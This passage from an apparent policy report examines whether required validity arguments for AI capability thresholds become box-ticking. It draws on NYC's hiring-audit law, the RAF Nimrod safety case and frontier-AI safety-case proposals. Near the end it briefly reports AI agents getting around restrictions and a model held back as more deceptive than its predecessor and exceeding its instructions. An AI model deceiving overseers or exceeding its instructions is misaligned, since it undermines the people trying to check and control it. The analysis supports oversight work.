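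If a reviewing institute announces only that it examined the elicitation and found it adequate, the public gets another conclusion without reasons. The institute could also publish what it examined, how long it spent, which assumptions it doubted and whether any reviewers disagreed, normally without revealing hazardous details.

Developers who choose their own reviewers will be tempted to avoid the most critical ones. Detroit Edison's offer was fairly generous because it would have let the union pick the psychologist. A regulator could similarly let outside critics nominate at least one qualified reviewer, subject to the same security checks as the others.

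Delayed publication would let some of the excluded readers examine the test later. Once a developer has replaced a test, it can publish the old questions if they are harmless, and outsiders can check whether the answer key was right and whether the questions matched the developer's description. New York required test companies to do roughly this. These checks come too late to affect the original release decision, but a developer has a reason to write its questions carefully if it expects outsiders to read them eventually.

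### Sorting the parts of the virus argument

For the virus example, a reasonable division might look like this:

| Step | Usually safe to publish | Usually for cleared reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Question format, marking method, number of refusals, agreement between markers, one sample question | The other questions and the answer key, while the test is in use |
| Generalization | Number of questions, how the developer selected them, confidence interval | Topic lists detailed enough to reconstruct the test |
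| Elicitation | Hours spent, tools, attempts per question, computing limits, whether the model still had its safety training | Methods of getting around safeguards that still work |
| Extrapolation | The type of attacker, results of the harmless laboratory study, known weaknesses in general terms | The dangerous steps that the questions stand in for, and routes to harm that the test missed |
| Decision | The cut-off, the reason for it, human scores, results that would change the conclusion | Specific weaknesses in the safeguards |

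The developer could publish nearly all of the generalization and decision steps. The main reason to keep the scoring step secret is that publishing it could expose the test questions, and that reason no longer applies once the developer retires them. The extrapolation step may contain hazardous information that justifies permanent secrecy.

Even there, the developer can usually publish that a gap exists and how large it is. It could say that its questions cover only some of the ways a model might help a novice, and that three cleared reviewers disagreed about whether the rest matter. Regulators and journalists would then know that the score of 41 is weaker evidence than it looks, without the disclosure revealing much of anything to an attacker.

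## How a required argument becomes box-ticking

Critics expect that if validity arguments become compulsory, developers will often submit everything a regulator asks for but ignore it themselves. They predict that regulators will file the arguments and developers will sell the same models on the same dates as they would have without the requirement.

### A launch date and a completed template

Whatever its length or neatness, a required document is box-ticking if the decision it is meant to justify would have been the same no matter what the document contained.

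Suppose the developer in the virus example announces in January that it will release its model on March 1. In the last week of February, an employee fills in a template with a heading for each of Kane's four inferences. She enters the score, the number of questions and the confidence interval. Under extrapolation, she writes that two biologists reviewed the questions and found them relevant. Every field is complete and every entry is true, but the argument is still box-ticking. If the biologists had told her that the questions had little to do with what stops novices in a laboratory, she would have worded the entry more vaguely, and the developer would still have released the model on March 1 with ordinary safeguards.

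A short argument can pass this test. The developer of a very small model might write half a page explaining that the model answered three of the 100 questions correctly and that 20 correct answers would have prompted a closer look. If that is true, the half page is worth more than the completed template.

An honest argument can also be wrong. A developer might run a laboratory study, be ready to delay the launch if the results are bad, and get a reassuring result by chance. That developer needs better evidence, but a box-ticking developer could get better evidence and ignore that too. Open non-compliance is different again, because a regulator can see that a developer has submitted nothing and punish it without judging anyone's reasoning.

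A validity argument can change a decision made by someone other than the developer. A regulator might read the February template, notice that the extrapolation step has little support, and require stronger safeguards. The argument would then have changed the outcome, although the developer never meant it to. Whether a mandate leads to box-ticking therefore depends on reviewers as well as developers.

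A regulator can look for box-ticking across many arguments, even though nobody can observe what would have happened with a different document. If an honest assessment would fail to support the below-threshold claim one time in ten, the chance that 50 independent arguments all support it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so an unbroken run of 50 would be suspicious. With 15 arguments, one for each provider at the top of the EU estimate, the chance is about 21%, and an unbroken run would be weak evidence of box-ticking. An unbroken run could also occur because developers dropped weak claims before submitting, which is what supporters of the requirement want.

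Dated records are more useful. If a developer writes down before testing which results would delay the launch, a reviewer can later compare the plan with what happened. Reed and colleagues graded company reports, none of which specified such results.

### How the document loses its effect

Box-ticking often starts when a developer chooses the conclusion first and then gathers evidence to fit it. The inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006 criticized its safety case for assuming from the start that the aircraft was safe. The psychologist Lee Cronbach, who helped introduce the idea of construct validity, objected to the same habit among test makers. In *Validity on Parole* (1980), he argued that people who validate a test should look for what is wrong with their interpretation of the scores and trust it only if it survives serious attempts to refute it. He later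 contrasted a strong program of validation, in which researchers state their theory and deliberately challenge it, with a weak one, in which they welcome almost any correlation between the test and something else.

Searching only for support makes a false claim easy to defend. Suppose a model is above the threshold, and each of five proxy tests has a 20% chance of making it look safe. If the developer runs all five and reports only the most favorable, the chance that it has a reassuring result to report is

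1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

if the tests are independent. Every sentence in its argument could still be true. Making developers list all the tests they ran would remove much of this advantage.

A template can then take the place of judgment. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them. Having the procedures brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. When a procedure gets in the way, staff keep it up for outsiders but do the work as they think best, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

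This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The developer's launch team and the employee who writes the validity argument could both do their jobs conscientiously and never speak to each other. A template makes box-ticking easier because the employee can complete a field without knowing why the answer matters. For example, she can enter a confidence interval of 31% to 51% without noticing that it includes the 50% cut-off. Meyer and Rowan's argument is theoretical, so it explains how ceremonial compliance arises but not how often it would happen at AI companies.

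Reviewers could still catch the problem, unless they only check that the document is complete. In *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the rapid growth of auditing in Britain, the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organization's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. A reviewer of validity arguments might similarly confirm that the developer has an elicitation policy and a sign-off procedure without asking whether one afternoon of elicitation was enough.

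Power also worried that organizations would change their work to suit the auditors. A developer might choose multiple-choice questions over a laboratory study because their scoring is easier to document. Unlike box-ticking, this would be a real effect of the requirement, but it would make the evidence worse.

Finally, a developer has little reason to write a serious argument if nobody penalizes a weak one. Box-ticking pays when

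S > dF

where S is what the developer saves by not writing a serious argument, d is the chance that the regulator catches the weak one, and F is the penalty. In the earlier cost example, S is $76 million, the expected cost of the argument and a possible halt together. The EU AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the cap is $600 million. Even the maximum fine would then deter box-ticking only if the regulator caught more than about 13% of weak arguments. Damage to the developer's reputation would add to F, but regulators rarely impose the maximum.

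### What reviews of published tests contain

Educational and psychological testing has had validity theory for decades, so its practice gives some idea of what to expect from AI developers. In *Sources of Validity Evidence for Educational and Psychological Tests*, Cizek, Rosenberg and Koons (2008) examined reviews of 283 tests in the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, which publishes independent experts' evaluations of tests. The reviews often covered a test's content and its relationship to other measures. They rarely mentioned evidence of how test takers arrived at their answers, and almost never mentioned evidence about the consequences of using the test, although the profession's 1999 standards named both as sources of validity evidence.

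Reviewers' overall verdicts were more closely related to how many kinds of evidence a test had than to the view of validity behind the test. Reviewers may have mostly counted evidence, or better tests may have come with more kinds of evidence, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Reviews may also leave out evidence that the publisher collected. And the study doesn't show whether any publisher would have withdrawn a test after an unfavorable finding, so it is better evidence of gaps in validation than of box-ticking.

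The gaps are still a warning for AI. Test publishers seem to collect the evidence that is easiest to get, and AI developers would be tempted to do the same. They could supply plenty of data on scoring and generalization but very little on extrapolation, which here means whether written answers predict practical help. A reviewer who looked only at the total amount of evidence might still be impressed.

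### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain software to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year, they must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates as the four-fifths rule does. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

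This law requires a measurement but not a validity argument, because nobody has to show that the software picks good employees. The law is still useful evidence of what companies do when they can largely decide whether a documentation duty applies to them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for the required documents from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so results may differ in other parts of the job market.

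These numbers don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the output. An employer without a posted report might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing report breaks the law. Consumer Reports emailed the employers for the study, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

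Employers' discretion may also explain why the published results look so good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but people in the auditing industry interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. The comparison is rough, because the 13 different reports contained an average of about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio can put a tool in violation. Stronger evidence of selective publication is that several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it.

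Those clients may have had a good financial reason. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year and adds that a federal or private lawsuit could cost much more. A developer that feared lawsuits might similarly prefer a fine to publishing a frank account of its test's weaknesses.

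Even an employer that publishes its audit can treat it as box-ticking. Under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on an audit's outcome, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.5 could post it and keep using the software. Other laws may give it a reason to stop. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to expressly recognize disparate-impact claims.

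The requirement did change at least one decision. An employer told the researchers that it had chosen not to use these tools for jobs in New York City, although it used them elsewhere. *Null Compliance* treats this kind of rethinking as the most likely way for the law to change the industry. But the employer was responding to the duty itself rather than to any audit finding, and nobody knows whether applicants for its New York jobs are now treated more fairly.

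#### The audit of the enforcers

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

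The department had also examined 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the quality of the bias audits and the independence of the people who carried them out. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had complied. The comparison does not cover employers that had posted no audit.

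If a regulator catches one problem in 17, or about 6%, the penalty in the earlier example would have to exceed $1.3 billion to deter box-ticking. This figure is rough because the auditors called their findings potential violations.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Its claim about non-compliance is weak, because most of the test complaints had been misdirected. The department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* says that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used.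 The Comptroller is probably more reliable on this point, because the auditors interviewed the department's staff and examined its procedures.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. Law firms and consultancies sell help with compliance, so they have an interest in telling employers to expect tougher enforcement.

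### Whether better enforcement would be enough

Supporters of validity arguments can reply, largely correctly, that New York's problems came from vague duties and weak enforcement, not from requiring companies to document what they do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it, and putting all the reports in one public repository. That would remove much of the uncertainty about who has to comply.

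If inspectors had enforced the existing law more strictly and tracked down every missing audit, the public would have seen more low impact ratios, but the law still wouldn't have required any employer to change its software. *Null Compliance* suggests a minimum ratio for this reason.

Vague requirements are a weaker excuse for missing evidence in educational testing, because the professional standards named the kinds of evidence that the reviews rarely mentioned. But the standards didn't require every kind for every test, and most publishers faced no legal penalty for leaving one out, so weak enforcement could still explain the gaps.

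The validation studies in the Detroit Edison case had an effect because the union had a reason to challenge the test and the arbitrator could act on what the studies showed. Job seekers in New York City have much less power. They can't sue under Local Law 144, and even trained students often couldn't find the audit reports.

Critics can answer that regulators are often short of staff, and that if supporters blame every failure on weak enforcement, nothing can discredit the requirement. That complaint is fair, because a mandate should be judged by the enforcement it is likely to get.

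A required argument would be easier to enforce for AI capability thresholds than for hiring software. A limit based on computing power identifies the developers regardless of how much weight anyone gives to a score, and a regulator can read every argument while there are only a few developers. But New York's officials missed problems in documents that consisted mostly of selection rates and impact ratios, and it takes much rarer expertise to judge whether a model's answers to written questions predict how much it could help someone with a virus. Developers would also keep some discretion over what they have to do. Under the EU Code, for example, a signatory makes its own case that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

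Mukundan and colleagues accept much of the objection to their own Validity Case. They warn that a completed template gives no assurance, and they don't count more documentation as evidence that decisions have improved. They want independent reviewers who know the field, can see the evidence and have the resources to examine the reasoning. Where feasible, they would set the standard of evidence before testing starts, which makes it harder to fit the evidence to a conclusion. They also say the proposal still needs empirical evaluation. If they are right about what reviewers need, critics only have to show that governments won't pay for proper review, not that validity arguments are useless.

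Connecticut's law on automated employment decisions, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Notices are cheaper than audits and easier to check, but an employer can issue one without learning anything about its software.

Another option is the safeguards-first rule, which answers the objection about delay and also makes neglect less dangerous. If nobody reads the argument, the stronger safeguards stay in place, and the developer has a reason to press for a decision. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, the software stays in use when nobody reads the audit. The safeguards-first rule doesn't help if reviewers approve everything, and developers waiting for a decision would pressure them to do so. To counter that, a regulator could have a second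 team review a random sample of the arguments in depth without knowing the first team's verdicts.

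## What the Nimrod safety case shows about written safety arguments

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. About 18 months earlier, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the aircraft, a written argument that it was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Critics of validity arguments can cite the episode as evidence that compulsory documents fail, though supporters can also use it to argue that somebody has to read them.

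### The fire on XV230

The aircraft, XV230, had been in service since 1969. In a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) said that the crew got a fire warning on September 2, 2006, within 90 seconds of finishing a mid-air refueling. The pilots turned toward Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the warning. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

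Most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators had to rely largely on photographs and recording equipment. The Review's executive summary, on Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* page, gives an overflow during refueling as the most likely source of the fuel and a leaking coupling as the next most likely. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that a hot-air duct ignited the fuel. The duct ran through a bay next to one of the fuel tanks, and pipes there could reach about 400°C.

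The danger had built up over 20 years. The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. Its successor connected another hot-air system in about 1979 and made mid-air refueling a permanent feature in about 1989. Crews and engineers became used to fuel leaks. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

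### Four years of work on the safety case

The MOD made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team managed the work and carried out the last phase, and the defense company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

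BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

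The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and didn't read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's complaint that neither had asked "some intelligent questions". The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". Until then, anyone who opened the file could have seen that nobody had properly assessed the duct, but the classification made it look as if somebody had assessed the risk and accepted it.

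BAE Systems responded to the Review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true of the source of the fuel, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the safety case, because leaving a potentially catastrophic fire hazard open would have been a serious failure even if XV230 had never caught fire. QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the report.

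Haddon-Cave traced the poor work to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Under this belief, writing the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. The flying record was weaker evidence than it looked. If a fleet suffers a fire of this kind once every 20 years on average, and the fires are independent, the chance that it goes 30 years without one is

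e^(−30/20) ≈ 22%

The early years were also weak evidence of the later risk, because the RAF had since changed the aircraft, flown it more intensively and kept it beyond its planned retirement. An AI developer can make the same mistake by relying on several years of harmless releases to argue that a more capable model is below a threshold.

### Faults common to military safety cases

The Nimrod's safety case had a lot in common with others that Haddon-Cave examined. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, repeats the Review's list of twelve faults:

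1. Safety cases are too long and full of impenetrable detail, often to justify a consultant's invoice.
2. The language is obscure.
3. Trivial hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones.
4. For older aircraft, the work often amounts to collecting design documents from decades ago.
5. Project teams hand the job to consultants who may never have seen the aircraft.
6. The people who fly and maintain the aircraft have too little say.
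7. The cost is out of proportion to the risk.
8. The authors describe an old aircraft as its designers intended it, and ignore wear and aging.
9. They write only to comply with the rules, and tend to give the answer the customer wants.
10. Auditors check the process and not the substance.
11. The authors argue that the aircraft is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.
12. The finished document sits on a shelf.

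Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, helped write its safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. This probably mattered more than the document's length or language, because the people who maintained the aircraft had the best chance of recognizing the danger from fuel near a hot pipe.

Lord Cullen, a judge who led several British accident inquiries, had already criticized railway safety cases for similar faults after the Ladbroke Grove train crash. His reports began to appear in 2001, the year BAE Systems started on the Nimrod safety case. One witness, a senior railway inspector, told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Cullen also heard that auditors checked paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. People in the field therefore knew about several of these faults before the MOD's contractors repeated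 them, which is a reason to doubt that a list of warnings in AI guidance would help much by itself.

A validity argument could have some of the same faults. The developer in the virus example could spend 40 pages on how it marked the answers and one paragraph on whether written answers predict practical help. It could hire consultants who had never watched a novice work in a laboratory. It could also test one version of the model and release another, or ignore the tools that users had connected to the model since the test, which would be like ignoring an aircraft's age.

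### "Risk Cases"

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change how people wrote them. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk and stop assuming the aircraft was safe. Each type of aircraft would have one document covering its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. The armed forces and the regulator would write and maintain it themselves, with a major role for frontline operators and maintainers. He wanted the documents to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

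Haddon-Cave said in 2013 that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, but the MOD rejected his new name for safety cases. The *MASSC*, a manual from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the MOD set up after the Review, still refers to "Air System Safety Cases" and uses the Nimrod as an example in its chapter on common pitfalls. Keeping the old name may matter little if authors have to look for ways the aircraft could fail, but a title that already contains the word "safety" doesn't encourage them to.

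John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, suggested a more useful wording. No system is absolutely safe, so they thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where they are not. A validity argument could similarly replace "the model cannot help a novice" with "these are the ways the model might help a novice, and this is the evidence about each". To write the second sentence, an author has to look for ways the model might help.

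The advice to bring the work in-house is harder to apply to AI. The RAF flies its own aircraft, so people with a personal interest in safety can write the document. An AI developer that writes its own validity argument is also working in-house, but like BAE Systems, it made the product and wants it approved. A regulator writing the argument would need access to the model and staff who understood the tests, and somebody else would have to check its work. As a reasonable compromise, the people who ran the tests could write the argument with help from biologists who train novices, and a reviewer from outside the company could challenge it.

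### Whether the argument or its readers failed

Supporters of written arguments have a strong reply. BAE Systems had listed the fatal hazard, H73, with a label showing that its assessment was unfinished. A reviewer who had read the reports and asked about the open hazards could have discovered the problem. On this view, the readers were at fault, because the list had recorded the hazard as it was supposed to.

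The design flaws were also much older than the safety case. Engineers and managers had failed to deal with the duct for more than 30 years, and for most of that time they had no duty to write a safety case. It is therefore hard to argue that the Nimrod would have been safer if the MOD had never asked for one.

Critics can answer that a bad document may be worse than none. Haddon-Cave himself says that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" and lulled people into a false sense of security. Without a safety case, an engineer might have demanded an inspection of every duct in the fleet after the 2004 rupture, but had less reason to if he or she thought that BAE Systems, the MOD and QinetiQ had all examined the hazards. Nobody can establish whether this happened, but false reassurance is a real danger of requiring arguments that reviewers don't read.

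Adding more reviewers wouldn't necessarily have helped, because all three organizations started from the same belief. Suppose three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a hazard. If they work independently, all three miss it 0.3³ ≈ 2.7% of the time. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that they all assume the aircraft is safe and hardly look. The chance that nobody finds the hazard is then

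0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³ ≈ 22%

A fourth reviewer with the same outlook would reduce this only to about 21%, but giving one of the original three the job of proving the aircraft unsafe could reduce it much further.

The evidence therefore counts mainly against arguments that nobody challenges, though it comes from a single accident. Haddon-Cave claimed that a proper safety case would have saved XV230, but he already knew which of the many hazards to look for. The evidence is also biased against safety cases, because investigators study them after crashes and not when they lead an engineer to fix a hazard by moving a pipe.

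### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticizes the method itself in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Even honest people are prone to this confirmation bias. In her view, engineers should look for ways a system could be unsafe and use what they find to change the design.

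If she is right, better enforcement will solve only part of the problem. A careful author could still persuade a careful reader with a one-sided argument that arranges the evidence around the desired conclusion. Haddon-Cave has a similar worry about Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller claims and connects them to evidence. The main claim is usually that the system is safe, and he warns that the exercise can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He has seen diagrams several yards long, which may impress readers without improving the argument.

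Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Kelly's 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?" describes the same problem and lists seven traps. One is the "apologetic" safety case, in which the authors explain away awkward facts to avoid redesigning the product. Another is a shortage of people able to challenge the assumptions. Defenders regard these as faults in how people write and review safety cases. They would fix them by assigning someone to attack the argument and by having the author look for hazards before claiming to control them.

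They can also point out that confirmation bias occurs without a written argument too. A developer that wants to launch on March 1 will probably read an ambiguous score as reassuring whether or not it writes down why. Writing the reasons down at least lets someone else find the weak assumption. This is a good reply to anyone who would abolish written arguments without replacing them. But Leveson would replace them with a search for hazards, and the reply doesn't show that a safety case adds anything to that search.

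Her objection applies to below-threshold claims, because "the model lacks the dangerous ability" is as convenient for a developer as "the aircraft is safe" was for BAE Systems. A rule could reduce the bias by making the developer first ask how the claim could be wrong. In the virus example, the developer would ask how a model that scored 41 might still give a novice substantial help. It might answer that the model could suggest an easier procedure or interpret photographs of a failed experiment. The developer would then have to test those possibilities or admit that it hadn't.

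### Whether safety-case regimes reduce accidents

Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and many other industries have since adopted them. There is surprisingly little direct evidence about how many accidents they prevent. *Safety Cases*, a 2020 paper by researchers who work on the method, still treats three basic questions as open: what needs safety cases are supposed to meet, how the practice meets them, and which research methods could measure whether it works.

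Much of the support for safety cases comes from practitioners' experience. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* calls them accepted best practice in Britain's safety-critical industries and lists potential benefits such as more structured thinking about risk. Haddon-Cave, who had more reason than most to be hostile, calls them "invaluable". Practitioners may well be right, but they can't observe the accidents that would have happened without safety cases.

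Offshore oil looks like a better test. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the inquiry and recommended that operators write safety cases, and regulations from 1992 required them. No British platform suffered a disaster on that scale in the following 20 years. But such disasters are so rare that 20 years is too short a period to show much. If one would have happened every 30 years on average without safety cases, the chance of 20 quiet years would still be

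e^(−20/30) ≈ 51%

It would take about 90 quiet years to bring that chance down to 5%.

Smaller events, such as gas leaks, are common enough to count, but even a large fall in leaks would be hard to attribute to safety cases because other things changed at about the same time. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to a different regulator, and operators had just seen what a fire could do to a platform. They might have spent more on valves and training even without safety cases. A convincing study would need to compare similar operators with and without a duty to write safety cases, or to follow a duty that a regulator introduced in stages. It would also have to separate the effect of the document from the effect of the inspections that came with it.

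The evidence is too weak for supporters to claim that safety cases have a proven record of reducing accidents, or for critics to use the Nimrod case to show that they don't work. This uncertainty matters for AI because advocates often recommend safety cases on the grounds that other dangerous industries use them.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine that recommendation and find that researchers who propose safety cases for advanced AI have borrowed the name and the general idea but dropped much of the method. If so, the success of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is a poor reason to expect them to succeed in AI. Their point is sound, but it assumes that the method worked in those industries, which the 2020 paper, another that Habli worked on, treats as something researchers still have to demonstrate.

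Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI researchers usually begin the argument too late. In other industries, engineers develop a safety case along with the product and maintain it until the product goes out of use. AI researchers mostly write safety cases for a finished model just before deployment, and come close to arguing that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the argument.

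A below-threshold claim often has this weakness. In the virus example, the developer could strengthen its claim with evidence from earlier in development, for instance by showing that it had removed specialist virology papers from the training data. This wouldn't prove that the model lacked the ability, since it might have learned enough from other texts. But it would give reviewers a reason, independent of the 100 questions, to believe the low score.

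Feakins and colleagues also find a gap in a template from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. The template connects the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly to evidence, without what is essentially a validity argument in between. A reader would see the claim and a set of test results, and would have to guess why the system's failure on those tests rules out every novel attack.

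Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts the whole approach. He expects safety cases to have bad effects on how people reason, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That describes good practice, but Greenblatt could fairly answer that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case also had a regulation describing good practice.

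#### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has gone further than most developers in trying to apply the idea. On September 28, 2026, after several incidents in which its AI agents got around restrictions, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

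The guidelines contain several protections that the Nimrod project lacked. According to Bu's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report with a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and the executive in charge of the run is answerable for the argument in performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically, whereas the Nimrod could keep flying for years with a hazard still open.

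The dissenting report is the most promising of these measures because it gives somebody the task that Leveson thinks is neglected in safety cases. Its value depends on whether its author can delay a training run without damaging their career. The people with a veto, such as the head of research and the chief scientist, also work for the company and may share its belief about whether the model is safe. An outsider would be less likely to share that belief but would need time to understand the training run.

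In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them. He doubts they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of risks. That worry is reasonable for AI, because a model may get around its restrictions in a way nobody thought to list. The Nimrod's hot-air duct shows that even a complete list isn't enough.

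The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slow down releases. This suggests that the requirements affect decisions, but it is the company's own account and doesn't separate the effect of the safety cases from that of the other new checks. OpenAI also cites its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions. That decision became public on the day OpenAI published the guidelines. It shows that bad test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but it is poor evidence that a written argument can.

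### From an aircraft to a single score

The comparison with validity arguments is strongest on how people behave, because the same things can happen whether the product is an aircraft or an AI model. A developer can choose its conclusion before making the argument, as BAE Systems and the MOD did. It can write "further work required" under extrapolation and still present the document to executives as complete. A reviewer can approve the document after reading only the slides.

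An aircraft's safety case, however, covers a whole system, including its fuel pipes, engines, maintenance and crew. A validity argument covers one inference, such as the step from a score of 41 to the claim that a model can't give a novice substantial help. This narrow scope makes it easier to review. Someone who reads only the most important part of a validity argument may have read most of it, whereas a reviewer of the Nimrod safety case had to find H73 among many other hazards. But readers can also expect too much of a validity argument. Even a flawless one about virology questions doesn't cover cyberattacks or theft of the model, and a regulator that treated it as a safety case would be as falsely reassured as the MOD was.

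Aircraft engineers can also rely on well-established physics. They know that fuel can ignite on a pipe at 400°C, and an inspector can open the bay and see how close the fuel is to the pipe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how well a model's answers to written questions predict the help it would give in a laboratory. A reviewer may suspect that the extrapolation is wrong without being able to point to a specific fault. Review alone would therefore achieve less for AI than it could have for the Nimrod, and more of the effort has to go into experiments such as the harmless laboratory study.

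The classification of H73 as "Tolerable" also shows a risk in the safeguards-first rule. Under that rule, the stronger safeguards stay in place while an assumption is unsupported. This is better than letting the Nimrod fly with 40% of its hazards open, but it gives the developer a strong reason to mark the assumption as resolved. If the developer changes "we don't know whether written scores predict practical help" to "experts consider this risk acceptable", a regulator should ask what new evidence the developer obtained in between, and keep the safeguards in place if there is none.

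## Whether explicit reasoning catches unsupported threshold claims

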